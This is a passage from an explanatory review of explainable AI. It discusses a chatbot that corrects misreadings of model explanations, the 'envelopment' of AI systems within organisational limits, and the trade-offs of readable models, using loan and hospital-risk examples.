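Many professionals say they would rather ask questions than receive a finished text. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up the idea of a dialogue without prompting, and the same number disliked having no indication of how accurate an explanation was.

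Xuan and colleagues let their nine interviewees question a chatbot about the credit-card model and found that it could answer every question yet leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. The chatbot gave a suitable explanation for each question but never mentioned that the explanation participants saw first could not have answered it. One participant still treated the inputs in a counterfactual as the most important ones after reading the feature attribution that ranked them.

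The researchers therefore redesigned the chatbot along the lines of "refutation texts", which teachers use to correct misconceptions. These texts name the mistaken idea, say why it is wrong and then give a better one. The new version, Explanation Navigator, handles a question in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It checks this against a written list of what the current explanation can and can't show.
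3. If there is a mismatch, it says so and gives the reason.
4. It then supplies an explanation that does contain the answer.

A language model handles the conversation, but ordinary programs calculate the explanations from the credit model. This prevents the language model from inventing numbers, though it could still describe them badly.

In the online test, the researchers compared the full guide with a version that stopped after the third step and with a short written note alone. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot, so they could not look up the answers. The table shows how often people correctly recognised that an explanation did not contain the information.

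| Help beforehand | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| A written note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| The full guide | 65.7% | 60.6% |

(For feature attribution, the paper's overall scores imply about 37% with the note and 73% with the full guide. The gain is much the same on either set of figures.)

People's scores also rose when the explanation did contain the answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% with feature attribution, which suggests they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Extra time may have helped, since the chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study. But it doesn't seem to explain why the full guide beat the other chatbot by 16 points on one kind of explanation and 26 on the other, because those two groups spent nearly the same time. People seem to let go of a wrong reading more easily when they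 also get the information they were looking for.

Of the ways to adapt explanations described here, this is the best tested, but a satisfaction survey could easily have missed its benefits. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. Among people who saw feature attributions, those who learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than did those who had just the note.

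Participants who used the guide still got more than a third of these questions wrong, and they took the test straight after the lesson. They also had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which a busy loan officer might not do. A language model sorted the questions they asked and classed 77.5% as being about something the explanation on the screen could not show. A bank might learn from this that it had chosen the wrong explanation to show first.

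### Changing the work so that people need less explanation

The loan officer in the earlier examples has the hard task of judging whether a score of 0.70 is wrong. Instead of having officers approve or reject the score, the bank could have them check the facts behind it, such as recent payslips and repaid loans, and then have the model score the corrected file. An officer can do this well without knowing how the model works. But officers would then miss faults in the model itself, so the bank would have to give someone else the job of looking for those faults over many cases.

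The changes to Kuro were partly a redesign of this sort. The software was originally designed for one seller working with one AI system, but about five sellers served each client, and they walked over to one another's desks for advice. The new version recorded colleagues' decisions, which made judging a price a shared task. Sellers used Kuro more after the changes, but it's unclear from this case whether they set better prices.

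An organisation can also restrict what the model does. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) borrows the term "envelopment" from robotics. A factory robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach, often marked by stripes on the floor. The robot can't cope with everything that might happen in a busy factory, so nobody else enters the envelope, which limits what can happen there.

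Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, had already applied envelopment to AI. According to Asatiani and colleagues, earlier discussions were conceptual, with examples such as self-driving cars and the game of Go. They extended the idea to an organisation, where people have to set and maintain the limits. Their methods include fixing the boundaries within which the model acts, selecting its training data carefully, and controlling which inputs it receives and where its outputs go.

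A hypothetical bank could use these limits instead of explanations. It trains an opaque model only on past loans to salaried employees, and uses it only for salaried applicants who want to borrow less than £5,000. The model doesn't use postcode. It may approve a loan but not refuse one, and every other case goes to an officer, who doesn't see a score.

| | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 |
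| Within the model's limits | 600 |
| Approved by the model | 420 |
| Sent to an officer | 580 |
| Refused by the model | 0 |

The model issues no refusals, so there are none to explain to applicants. The officers will need 145 hours to do 580 reviews at 15 minutes each. Self-employed applicants will also wait longer than salaried ones, which the bank may find hard to justify. The officers must still give reasons for their own refusals.

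The evidence for envelopment is a case study of an organisation that Asatiani and colleagues judged to have used it successfully. *Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems*, a related article by Asatiani and Malo, draws on a study at the Danish Business Authority. The case shows that a public agency can manage opaque models through envelopment. A study of one agency can't show how many mistakes the limits prevented, or whether a less careful organisation would keep to them.

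If Michigan's unemployment agency had used its system only to flag cases, not to accuse people of fraud, it would have made no fully automated fraud findings. But many of the findings that involved staff were wrong too. This suggests that limiting the software's outputs protects people only if the staff who receive them have the time, information and authority to check them.

### Models that people can read directly

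A post-hoc explanation is a separate approximation of the model and might be wrong, so a user has to trust both the model and the explanation. People can read a "white box" model directly, so they don't need a separate explanation. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) gives decision trees and linear regression as examples of such models.

The usual objection to models that are easy to understand is that they tend to be less accurate. A single decision tree, for instance, is easy to follow, but combining many trees through gradient boosting improves the predictions and makes them far harder to explain. Asatiani and colleagues present envelopment as a way to use the more accurate model without unacceptable risk.

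Replacing an opaque model with a slightly less accurate readable one could be worthwhile if people catch more of the readable model's mistakes. Suppose an opaque model is right 80% of the time, and officers accept 90% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They make the right decision in 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 80% of cases. Suppose a readable model is right 78% of the time, and officers accept 90% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. They then make the right decision in 0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.50 = 81.2% of cases. Officers make more correct decisions with the readable model as long as they accept fewer than about 55% of its mistakes. Experiments would need to test whether being able to read a model makes people that much more alert.

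The available evidence is discouraging. In Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, practitioners given charts of a readable model did barely better than those given SHAP charts, and worse than the control group. This shows that trained people can have a readable model in front of them and still not read it carefully, though it doesn't make such models useless.

Patients face a more basic difficulty. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish whether at least some party can trace how a model works from whether a particular person can make sense of it. Take an invented formula for the risk that a heart patient will return to hospital:

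$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.0 + 0.5\,a + 0.8\,k$$

Here $p$ is the risk, $a$ is the number of previous admissions, and $k$ is 1 if the patient has kidney disease and 0 if not. A data scientist would call this completely readable. The 0.5 doesn't add the same amount of risk for everyone, though a patient might reasonably assume it does. For a patient without kidney disease, a first admission raises the risk from 12% to 18%. For a patient with kidney disease and one earlier admission, a second admission raises it from 33% to 45%. Someone has to write an explanation to tell patients this, and that explanation can be as unclear as any other.

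A person who reads the formula correctly still learns only what the model does. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use an older framework that compares the model, the user's understanding and reality, with a possible gap between each pair. A readable model can narrow the gap between the user's understanding and the model. It can help narrow the gap between the model and reality only if the reader knows something about the real cases and can get the model changed. Michigan's agency could read all of its own rules, but they still produced wrong figures for what people had earned each week.

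Experts can sometimes check an opaque model's answers against the evidence without inspecting the model. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on radiologists whose AI system disagreed with their assessment of a scan. The radiologists could not see how the system had reached its answer, so they examined the scan again.
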